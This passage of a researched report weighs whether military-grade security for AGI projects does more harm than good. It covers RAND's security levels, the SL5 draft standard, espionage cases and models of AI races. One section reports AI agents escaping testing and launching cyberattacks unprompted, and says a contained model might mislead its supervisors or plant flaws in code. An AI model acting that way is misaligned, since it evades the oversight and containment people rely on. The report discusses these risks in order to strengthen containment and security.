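# Could military-grade security for an AI project do more harm than good?

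## What is military-grade security for an AI project, and why might it do harm?

Military-grade security for an AI project means the kind of protection that states give their weapons programmes: guarded sites, computer networks with no outside connection, staff who have passed a background investigation, and a counter-intelligence team that looks for spies among them. The projects in question aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people at nearly all mental work. As far as outsiders can tell, no AI company has military-grade security today. The dispute over whether one should is largely among people who agree that AGI would be dangerous.

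Military-grade security is meant to stop rivals from stealing an AI model, which is more or less a very large file that a thief need only copy. If rivals can steal what the leading project builds, that project loses its lead (the time by which it is ahead), and with it the time it might have spent on caution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on AI safety, wants AGI projects to have strong security. But in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), he suspected that a project seeking military-grade security would defeat its own purpose. He thought that only a state could supply it, that putting such a state in charge would probably be bad for the project, and that the attempt itself would change how people think.

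How far military-grade security for an AI project might do more harm than good depends on what the security consists of. Most of the public detail about that dates from 2024 or later.

### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that they are a good target because a thief who takes them doesn't need the vast computing power, data and know-how required to train a leading model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). He also needs the architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, but he may be able to work it out from the weights. He can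 then use the model unmonitored and without the developer's restrictions.

The weights take up terabytes, which makes them easier to protect because a copy takes time to move and shows up in network traffic. A company can also keep all its copies on a few machines.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, are not bulky in this way. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion study from RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance with a language model halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year from better methods alone, and a rival who learns the methods gets the gain without doing the research. The methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of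 a screen can give one away. The experts consulted for the study thought that even weak attackers had a good chance of getting insights through people, for instance through an employee who talks too freely at a conference.

### The five security levels

People in the field mostly use a scale from RAND's 2024 study to describe how well a company protects its weights. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined each security level as the protection a system needs against the matching class.

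| Level | Attackers it should defeat | Some measures that first appear there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, disgruntled employees, rich terrorist groups, industrial spies | Tight control over who can reach the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
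| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The same intelligence agency can appear in both of the last two rows, because SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority the agency gives to stealing the weights. RAND estimates that the leading agencies can run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, while even the strongest states give top priority to only a few.

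RAND also words its claim about the top level more cautiously. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. The experts behind the scale agreed much more about its lower levels than its upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out anybody, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They argued most over measures that would reduce a company's productivity, hinder collaboration and disrupt its existing culture, and they differed widely on how much those measures would help. So military-grade security, which corresponds roughly to SL5, is a best guess by experts who disagree, and nobody has shown that it works for an AI company.

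### What SL5 asks for

RAND's SL5 standard requires that weights not serving customers stay on a network with no outside connection, and that nobody, however senior, get near them without supervision. Software and hardware must come from inside the organisation or from an extremely reliable supplier. Guards protect executives and anyone else who handles sensitive material. Security takes priority over convenience even in an emergency, so an engineer may not plug in an outside device to repair a critical system. The overall protection should match what the American government requires for its Top Secret intelligence. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve this, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

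Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a more detailed plan. It is a first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), with a warning that being named does not imply endorsement. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to a thousand people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

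For buildings, the draft borrows from ICD 705, the US directive on rooms where officials handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Soundproofing stops eavesdroppers, and metal shielding blocks the faint radio signals from computers that a spy outside could read. People enter through a mantrap, a small chamber with two interlocking doors. The rules ban cameras, microphones and wireless devices, including phones, inside.

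The whole research network is air-gapped, which means no cable or radio link connects it to any outside network. It can still span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, if every site meets the same rules and the traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different makers. The most capable models run only in parts of this network that the draft calls Weight Enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed beforehand, so a researcher cannot run improvised experiments on the machine that holds the weights.

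A physical cap on outgoing data would make a model's weights slow to steal. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes up one terabyte, which is eight trillion bits, and the link passes at most 100,000 bits a second. Copying the model out would take 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years, even if no one noticed the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only while the weights are far larger than the answers that legitimately need to leave. The cap might also make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, as companies like to do, because they would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks.

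The draft also calls for AI processors that prove their identity with a built-in secret key, block access by their host computer, encrypt what they send to one another, and resist physical tampering. Current commercial chips fall short of this, and a company cannot add these features in a crisis because manufacturers decide on them years before a chip goes on sale. The racks around the processors need shielding that weakens escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

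Thiergart and colleagues also sort staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire Americans complete for a government security clearance. From the third level upwards, employees report their foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth they also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only people at the fifth level may enter the protected zone without an escort, and there must always be two of them.

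The draft is an attempt to get military-grade security without the military, which bears directly on Yudkowsky's doubt. The company's own security chief accredits buildings, a job the government's rules give to an official, and the draft's sensitivity levels replace government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure that this can succeed. A company may search only the records the law allows it to, and they leave open whether private vetting can be good enough or whether firms will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legislation. Some of the better equipment, such as the NSA's most trusted encryption devices, is available only to the government and its contractors.

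Protecting insights at the same level would intrude further on daily life. The central principle for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is compartmentalisation, which gives each worker only the information their task requires. The top two of their five levels include isolated compartments for teams and suppliers, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, since a company can restrict access to a file far more easily than it can control what people tell each other. They add that companies may be unable to implement some of these measures without government help.

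A project at SL5 would also look different to outsiders than today's AI companies do, because the isolation that the 2026 draft requires rules out an ordinary public service. RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research itself, whose best models create value by doing that research rather than by serving customers.

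### Where the leading companies stand

The *Financial Times* has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below it. The Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper that carried the story with material from Reuters, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not confirm the rating, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

The claim is still plausible, because a named critic and one of the two companies have said much the same thing. Sehjal Gupta's *Hindustan Times* report, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House. She has researched how well the two companies protect themselves and thinks neither has fully reached SL3. Gupta also notes that Anthropic admitted in a risk report that its protections would not hold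 against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and that it believed no leading developer had protections that would. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, so the admission probably deserves more weight than the anonymous rating.

Anthropic had not promised more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the company's list of attackers its security standard covers: criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use known techniques against many targets. The standard does not cover an operation that a state designs specifically for Anthropic. The company expected to need a stricter standard later to protect its weights against state-level thieves.

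The companies have nevertheless adopted some practices of secret programmes. According to Babel, a Ukrainian news site relaying a July 2025 *Financial Times* story, OpenAI began dividing its staff into information "tents" in the summer of 2024. People working on the model that became o1, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague belonged to the Strawberry tent before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI, a private company in ordinary San Francisco offices, also moved much of its technology onto offline systems, put fingerprint readers on some doors, and blocked every internet connection it had not specifically approved.

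The companies have not gone further partly because of cost and speed. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting staff access could slow the development of models. 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, citing the same story, reports that security experts blame cost, competition and limited government involvement. Rosen wants the government to supply classified threat assessments and specialist skills. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the companies themselves could do a lot more and should be required to.

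### Yudkowsky's doubt, premise by premise

Yudkowsky raised his doubt in a 2017 draft. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, published it nearly unchanged in May 2022, after the staff had tried several times and failed to produce a revision they liked. He and Yudkowsky agreed to add reminders of its age throughout. It is fair to read the draft as working notes.

The notes describe what MIRI called an operationally adequate project. A strategy summary that MIRI shared in 2017, which Bensinger quotes in the discussion below the text, lists the requirements. The project needs strong operational security and research closure (the ability to keep results inside the project). It needs a commitment to the common good and trustworthy command, by which Yudkowsky means control by people who understand the dangers and will not undo the safety measures. It also needs a security mindset, sufficient resources,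 a heavy emphasis on alignment (the work of making an AI do what its makers intend), and enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI knew of no project that met all these conditions.

Yudkowsky grades projects on each dimension, from "token" up to "excellent". His "adequate" grade for security already includes staff screening similar to a government clearance and an isolated server room with guards inside. Military-grade security is the "excellent" grade, and his only doubt is about going that far.

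RAND drew up its scale seven years after Yudkowsky wrote, so his description doesn't match it exactly, but a guarded and isolated server room with screened staff is roughly SL4, with a few features of SL5. Companies at SL3 or below fall short of what Yudkowsky considers adequate. Anyone who quotes him to argue against better security at OpenAI or Anthropic today has misread him.

His reason for stopping short of the top grade is very brief. Spelled out, it has three premises:

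1. Only a state can supply military-grade security.
2. A state able to supply it is unlikely to offer trustworthy command or a commitment to the common good.
3. The attempt to get such security changes general mindsets for the worse.

He concludes from these three premises that the attempt would probably be counterproductive. This report calls them the supply premise, the command premise and the mindset premise.

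If only powerful states can provide the protection (the supply premise), and powerful states make untrustworthy commanders (the command premise), then a project that gets the protection loses one of the things that made it worth protecting. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a government such as Iceland's. Iceland has no standing army and nothing like a great power's intelligence services, so even a developer who trusted its government completely could not get from it a defence against a thousand elite attackers with a billion dollars. The states that can provide that defence have large armed forces and spy agencies, and Yudkowsky distrusts their command.

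The public evidence supports a weaker supply premise than Yudkowsky's. RAND wrote of "assistance" from the national security community. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern AI, likewise links the upper end of SL4 and SL5 to the state's intelligence and security agencies. A state can vet a company's employees and warn it about spies without taking charge of the company. Providing this help does give the state some influence, because an agency that grants clearances can also refuse them, and a company that depends on classified help may find it awkward to say no to the people who provide it. But inferring state control from state help requires a separate argument, which Yudkowsky's notes do not contain.

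Under the mindset premise, the harm comes sooner, because a project would suffer it just by trying to achieve military-grade security, even if the state turned it down or the security never worked. The premise also doesn't depend on a state's involvement, so a company that built SL5 entirely on its own might avoid the problem of command and still suffer this one.

Yudkowsky never said whose mindsets he meant. He may have meant the project's own researchers, who might come to see colleagues as risks and outsiders as enemies. He may have meant officials, who might start to think of AGI as a weapon once they had agreed to guard it like one. Or he may have meant rival governments. International relations scholars describe a "security dilemma," in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so it responds in kind. Each reading is reasonable and can be tested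 against history, but applying his few words to states and developers is an interpretation.

The argument is also missing a step. If all three premises are true, the attempt would do harm, but whether it would do more harm than good depends on how bad the alternative is. A project without such protection may lose its weights to the kind of state that Yudkowsky would not want in command. In his notes, he does not compare that harm with the harm of the attempt.

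### Theft, secrecy, state control and the national project

People who argue about this tend to run together four things that can come apart.

RAND's levels measure protection against theft, which means stopping others from copying the weights or learning the methods. Capability secrecy means hiding what a system can do. A company can lock up its weights and still publish its test results, or it could keep quiet about a new model and protect it badly.

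State control means that the government gives the orders. A government can control a secret project, and it can help protect a project it doesn't control. Declaring a national project means publicly announcing that the country intends to build AGI as a country. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a US national project to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It calls for both better security and state direction, and uses the nuclear chain of command as a model for preventing any one person or group from using the technology unchecked. Supporters of the proposal want all of these measures together, but a government could also declare a national project and leave private firms to do the work and give the orders.

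The supply premise concerns only guarding weights and insights, since keeping a test result secret doesn't require a state's help. The command premise concerns state control, so it would not apply to a company that could reach SL5 with some outside help while keeping its own management.

The mindset premise is harder to tie to one cause, because the cause depends on whose mindset is in question. Rival governments seem more likely to be alarmed by capability secrecy and a declared national project than by protection against theft. Secrecy leaves them guessing at what they face, and the declaration shows them that a competitor state is aiming for AGI. For the project's researchers, protection against theft may be enough to change their mindset, because it includes compartmentalisation, which determines whom they can talk to at work.

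In practice the four tend to occur together. An SL5 model runs on an isolated network, so neither the public nor rivals can use it. Unless the project reports what the model can do, guarding it against theft will also hide its capabilities, even if nobody intends that. Thiergart and colleagues even count a model's outputs among the things to protect, because a rival could use them to train an imitation. The SL5 Task Force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5 and that, on the present path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. A company in that position would need the missing protection quickly, and the fastest way to get it would be from the government.

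## Why do others hold that weak security is the greater danger?

People who see theft as the main danger worry at least as much about the project losing its lead as about the stolen model itself. A project well ahead of its nearest rival can spend months testing a system, or decline to run one that looks dangerous, without being overtaken. It loses that freedom if the rival has just copied its best model. Yudkowsky's notes leave out this comparison.

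### What a theft would cost

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race to build superintelligence. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research on its own, just before such models begin to improve AI very quickly. He argues that China could put copies to work at once, even if its own research had been far behind. The United States and China would then have to race through the most dangerous stage of development. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States might still finish first, but that a lead of one or two months would leave no margin for safety work, rather than the reasonable margin that one or two years would allow.

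He was even more worried about the theft of methods, because companies were already working out the key ones. He thought American methods could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, whereas US export controls on chips raise Chinese costs perhaps threefold. He also predicted that the companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, because a company still has its methods after someone copies them.

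Besides the risk of theft by a rival government, *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns of threats from criminals and terrorists. If they stole a model's weights, they could use the model for help with weapons, even though the developer had trained it to refuse such requests.

Some formal work supports the worry about rivals catching up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a new technology before they have learned how to make it safe. In this model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Theft is a quick way to catch up, so it could lead a state that would otherwise have held back to deploy a dangerous system too.

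There is also some experimental evidence that people's caution depends on where they stand in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players of a game chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. This gives the theft argument less support than it seems to, because that argument is mostly about a leader who has lost most of its lead but is still in front.

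The theft argument also depends on how the leader uses its lead. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks". But a company may be a year ahead of China and only weeks ahead of another American company. Protecting its weights from Chinese spies would not widen its lead over the American competitor, so it might spend none of that year on managing risks.

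A project can also lose its lead without any theft, because rivals do their own research and can buy some of what they need. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that Chinese labs buy training data from American firms and use it to train their models. Guards and isolated networks would not stop those sales.

### The calls for state-level protection

Aschenbrenner argues that companies underinvest in security because of competition. If only one company accepts measures that slow its research by 10%, it falls behind the others. If all American companies accept them, none loses ground to the others, and the country keeps most of its advantage over China. He would rather American research ran at 90% of its speed than at full speed with everything stolen. He also expects the government to demand a security crackdown eventually, which will delay companies more if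 they have to start from nothing.

Aschenbrenner doesn't think companies can protect their model weights alone. A security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still be able to steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that getting the chance of theft below 10% would take, more or less, a government project. Aschenbrenner accepts something close to Yudkowsky's supply premise but draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks theft is worse than government involvement.

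His own evidence should make him less confident about what governments can do. His list of successful espionage includes the infiltration of an air-gapped atomic weapons programme and the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect, but argues that nobody else has the legal powers and expertise needed.

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study that introduced the five security levels, has a more gradual plan. In a proposal for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, he calls for a national "sprint" of two to three years towards SL5. He agrees with Aschenbrenner that competition discourages spending on security, and adds that companies bear only part of the harm when their defences fail. For example, a foreign state might plant a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war, which would not hurt the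 company's profits in peacetime.

Nevo wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them yet. He calls this "optionality" and argues that it would not by itself slow AI development. The government would start with a feasibility study and small pilot data centres that can run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, the pilots could also house any model that turns out, after training, to need the strongest protection. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. Teams from the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter to test their defences.

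This plan partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, because preparing for SL5 doesn't commit anyone to putting a project under state command. But a company that moves its best model into a government building gives the government a lot of control over that model, whatever the terms of the contract.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books about the harms of excessive government secrecy, is an unusual advocate for more of it. His *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports disclosure but points out that it does nothing to stop spies. He also thinks time is short, since secure data centres and supply chains take years to build and models improve in months.

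Arnold would sort models by risk, based on abilities such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making. The government would leave low-risk models unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to publish safety evaluations and keep secret the most sensitive parts, such as weights and new methods. Only high-risk models would get something close to military-grade governance, with government-audited data centres, federal clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He thinks a full equivalent of the Manhattan Project may not be necessary.

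Applying the strictest rules to only a few models limits the rules' drawbacks, but those models are also the most likely to worry a rival. Arnold's classification system would also hide more than the weights, and he doesn't discuss how other governments might react.

More recently, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to them as a business decision. This directly addresses Aschenbrenner's complaint about incentives, but it leaves open how much authority over a company the government should gain along with that responsibility.

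### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Both Aschenbrenner and Arnold cite the case of a former Google engineer, a Chinese national, whom US prosecutors accused of stealing AI technology from the company. Aschenbrenner could cite only an arrest and Arnold only an indictment, but in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The case shows that an insider can take AI secrets from a large company with a serious security department, although it involved technical secrets rather than the weights of a leading model.

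A newer case is so far only an accusation. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room at its San Francisco offices. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the recorder was plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They allege that he planned to plant others around the building, and that a bag he left in another room held a similar recorder, his wallet and his identification. ynet's *סערה ב-OpenAI*, an Israeli news report, adds that he had worked there since July 2025, was not authorised to enter the conference room, and faces up to five years in prison.

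No court has yet decided whether he did it. The complaint doesn't explain what he wanted the recordings for. OpenAI, which fired him, has found no sign that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group set up to deal with advanced AI, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake American companies. But as Asianet Newsable notes, he did not claim that a state was behind it, and the man's nationality doesn't show that one was.

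If the allegations are true, the case supports RAND's warning about leaks through conversation. The conference room had no security camera when someone planted the recorder. The SL5 draft's strict rules on rooms and devices are meant to prevent this kind of recording, but much cheaper measures would also prevent it, and OpenAI found the device without military-grade security.

There is good evidence that insiders steal AI secrets, but none of the convictions or public charges in these cases involves a state stealing the weights of a leading model. Successful spies don't usually end up in court, so we can't judge from prosecutions how common such thefts are. Anthropic's admission that its defences would not hold against the best state hackers is probably better evidence of the danger than the court record.

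### Barriers that also keep an AI in

Military-grade security has another benefit, which Yudkowsky's case against it leaves out. An isolated network makes it harder for a thief to steal a model, and also harder for the model to escape or to act on the outside world in ways nobody asked for. Aschenbrenner calls security the first line of defence against AI systems whose aims differ from their makers'. He suggests that people would feel very stupid if they failed to contain such a system because they had not built and tested it on an isolated cluster.

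This concern was hypothetical when Yudkowsky wrote in 2017. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating computers) took unauthorised actions several times, including attacks on outside systems. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes agents that broke out of testing and launched cyberattacks without instruction. He expects such events to bring governments further into AI development.

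Several of the measures in the SL5 draft would help against both dangers. A cap on outgoing data slows any transfer of the weights, whoever starts it. A rule that the machines run only code that staff have tested and signed would limit what an agent could do with a program it had just written. But an AI system inside the project has opportunities that an outside thief lacks. It might mislead the people who supervise it, or put flaws into code that they then approve. A project that wanted to contain its own model would have to treat it as a possible insider threat, which is a different job from vetting employees.

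The need to contain a dangerous model is a reason to isolate it even if no rival were trying to steal it. It is a much weaker reason to keep the model's capabilities secret or put the project under state control. Outside inspectors could learn what the model can do without it being connected to the internet.

### How much delay is security worth?

Aschenbrenner's comparison of 90% of a research programme with 0% assumes that weak security loses everything and strong security loses nothing. A more realistic calculation would include some chance of theft under either level of security. The numbers here are illustrative.

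Suppose a project has a 12-month lead and two years of work left before it reaches AGI. If a rival steals its work, its lead shrinks to 2 months. With weak security the chance of theft is 50%, so the expected lead is half of 12 plus half of 2, or 7 months. Strong security cuts the chance of theft to 10%.

| Security | Chance of theft | Lead if no theft | Lead after theft | Expected lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
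| Weak | 50% | 12 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| Strong, no slowdown | 10% | 12 months | 2 months | 11 months |
| Strong, work 10% slower | 10% | 9.3 months | 2 months | 8.6 months |
| Strong, work 20% slower | 10% | 6 months | 2 months | 5.6 months |

A 10% slowdown stretches the remaining 24 months to about 26.7, which uses up 2.7 months of the lead. A 20% slowdown stretches them to 30 and uses up 6. Above the break-even point of about 16%, the project would on average have a longer lead by accepting the higher risk of theft. RAND likewise warns in a study of how to govern AI security that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and harm American competitiveness.

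The result depends heavily on when the slowdown starts. With five years of work left, even a 10% slowdown would leave an expected lead of only 5 months, less than under weak security. With one year left, a 20% slowdown would still leave 8.3 months. This favours Nevo's idea of preparing early and applying the strictest measures late, provided nobody steals the important secrets in the meantime. Aschenbrenner thinks methods need protection years before weights do, so a late start may not be an option for methods.

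The chance of having enough time for safety work can also matter more than the average lead. If the project needs at least five months to make its system safe, it has a 50% chance of getting them with weak security and a 90% chance with strong security and a 20% slowdown, even though its average lead is shorter in the second case. If it needs eight months, the same slowdown rules them out, and the gamble on weak security looks better. So the value of security depends partly on how long safety work takes, which nobody knows.

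### If the rival speeds up

The table assumes that the rival's speed is fixed, which critics of military-grade security would dispute. The rival in the example is 36 months from AGI. If seeing guards and isolated data centres makes it work 10% faster, it needs only about 32.7 months. The expected lead with strong security then falls from 11 months to about 8 if the security doesn't slow the project, and from 8.6 to about 5.7 if it slows the project by 10%. Strong security still beats weak security if only one of these effects occurs, but both together leave the project worse off than weak security would.

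*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Protecting a project is not the same as racing, but a rival may not be able to tell the difference from outside. Economists and political scientists have tried to work out with formal models whether it also matters what the rival knows about the project's progress.

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

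A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two bitter enemies (*e* = 1), with *µ* = 2, turn out to have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2. If both teams know both numbers, the stronger one sets its safety at 0.4, the gap between their capabilities. If it set its safety any higher, the weaker team could win by dropping most of its precautions, and it would do so because a bitter enemy prefers any chance of success to losing. The risk of disaster is therefore 60%.

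If each team knows only its own capability, then under the formula it sets its safety at half that capability. The stronger team chooses 0.8, and the risk is 20%. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both choose complete safety and there is no risk.

Knowing a rival's capability can also reduce the risk. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4, the gap would be 1.2, and a leader who knew this would take every precaution, while one who didn't would still set its safety level at 0.8. Averaged over all possible capabilities, though, this knowledge increases the risk. The formulas give an average risk of zero when teams know no one's capability, one in three when each knows only its own, and five in twelve when they all know each other's as well.

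Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, which favours closure. Their model includes no theft, so the finding is about keeping capabilities secret. Secrecy also removes only part of the risk, because each project still knows its own progress. In this example, the risk falls from about 42% to 33%.

The same formulas support the theft argument. In the full-information case, where teams can see each other, the leader's safety depends directly on the size of its lead. If theft shrinks that lead from 1 to 0.2, a leader facing a bitter enemy goes from complete safety to an 80% chance of disaster. Theft may also bring in new competitors, and adding a third team in the full-information case raises the average risk from about 42% to 53%.

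Armstrong and colleagues note two limits on the case for secrecy. First, open information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and small differences in capability matter little compared with risk-taking. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is about 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private. Second, secrecy can make it harder to build trust. This may matter more, because lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. With *µ* = 2, two teams with *e* = 0.5 that can see each other's capabilities face a risk of about 23%. If they then hide their capabilities, and the secrecy makes them bitter enemies, the risk rises to 33%.

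### Later models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also consider races in which a small lead doesn't guarantee victory. They call a race more decisive if a small advantage in performance produces a larger increase in the chance of winning, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They keep the earlier paper's three cases of unknown, private and public information, but find that revealing rivals' capabilities can either ease or intensify competition. States may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but the pressure to cut corners grows if they discover that they are close.

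On this account, a project well ahead of its rivals might make the race safer by revealing its lead, while one only slightly ahead might do better to hide it. This advice would be hard to follow for long, because once rivals knew that a project published its results only when it was far ahead, they would take its silence as a sign that they were close behind.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a different choice, in which two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting risk. The first to get AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the added danger of catastrophe. The countries have equal chances of being first if they move at the same pace, but a country that keeps to the normal pace while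 the other accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*.

If the other country holds back, accelerating raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but will accelerate if it expects the other to.

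Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that keeps its normal pace has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. If the shared loss is 10, both countries race. If it is 30, both can keep holding back, as long as each believes the other will too.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint requires ways to share information and verify what the other side is doing. Their model and Armstrong's concern different information, although the results sound like opposites. In Armstrong's model, a team learns how capable its rival is and has no way to agree on a slower pace. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries already know the rewards and risks, but that each needs to find out whether the other is accelerating. They criticize the earlier model for not explaining why states invest in the race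 to begin with.

The RAND model also leaves out theft. A country that can steal the winner's system loses less by coming second, so theft would move *B* closer to *A* and weaken the incentive to race. Good security would do the reverse. If it widened the difference between first and second from 80 to 130, the gain from accelerating would rise from 20 to 32.5, enough to turn the second example into a prisoner's dilemma. Security could therefore protect the leader's time for caution but also strengthen the incentive to race.

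*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) most directly challenges the case for closure. In its model, two firms advance a technology, and the further it advances, the greater the danger of a disaster that wipes out both. Each firm can stop for good at any time. When the danger is high enough compared with the profit from continuing, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh point out that *Racing to the Precipice* is a static model with a single choice of safety level, so it cannot capture what happens when one competitor sees another stop.

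If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, a firm can stop, confident that its rival will follow, and the race ends by a definite point. If firms find out slowly, the race goes further. If they find out very slowly, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A project hidden behind SL5 security could face this problem, because it might halt work on a dangerous system and be unable to convince anyone that it had.

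Fudenberg and Koh find that openness doesn't always help. When the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can do harm at first, because each is tempted to wait to see whether the other stops before doing so itself. Faster detection still eventually makes stopping safe for both. When trust is low enough, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium.

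## Does protecting a project alarm rival states?

The rival's 10% speedup in the example above was only an illustration. Scholars of international relations have tried to work out when one state's precautions provoke another. Their theory begins with states that mean each other no harm.

### The security dilemma

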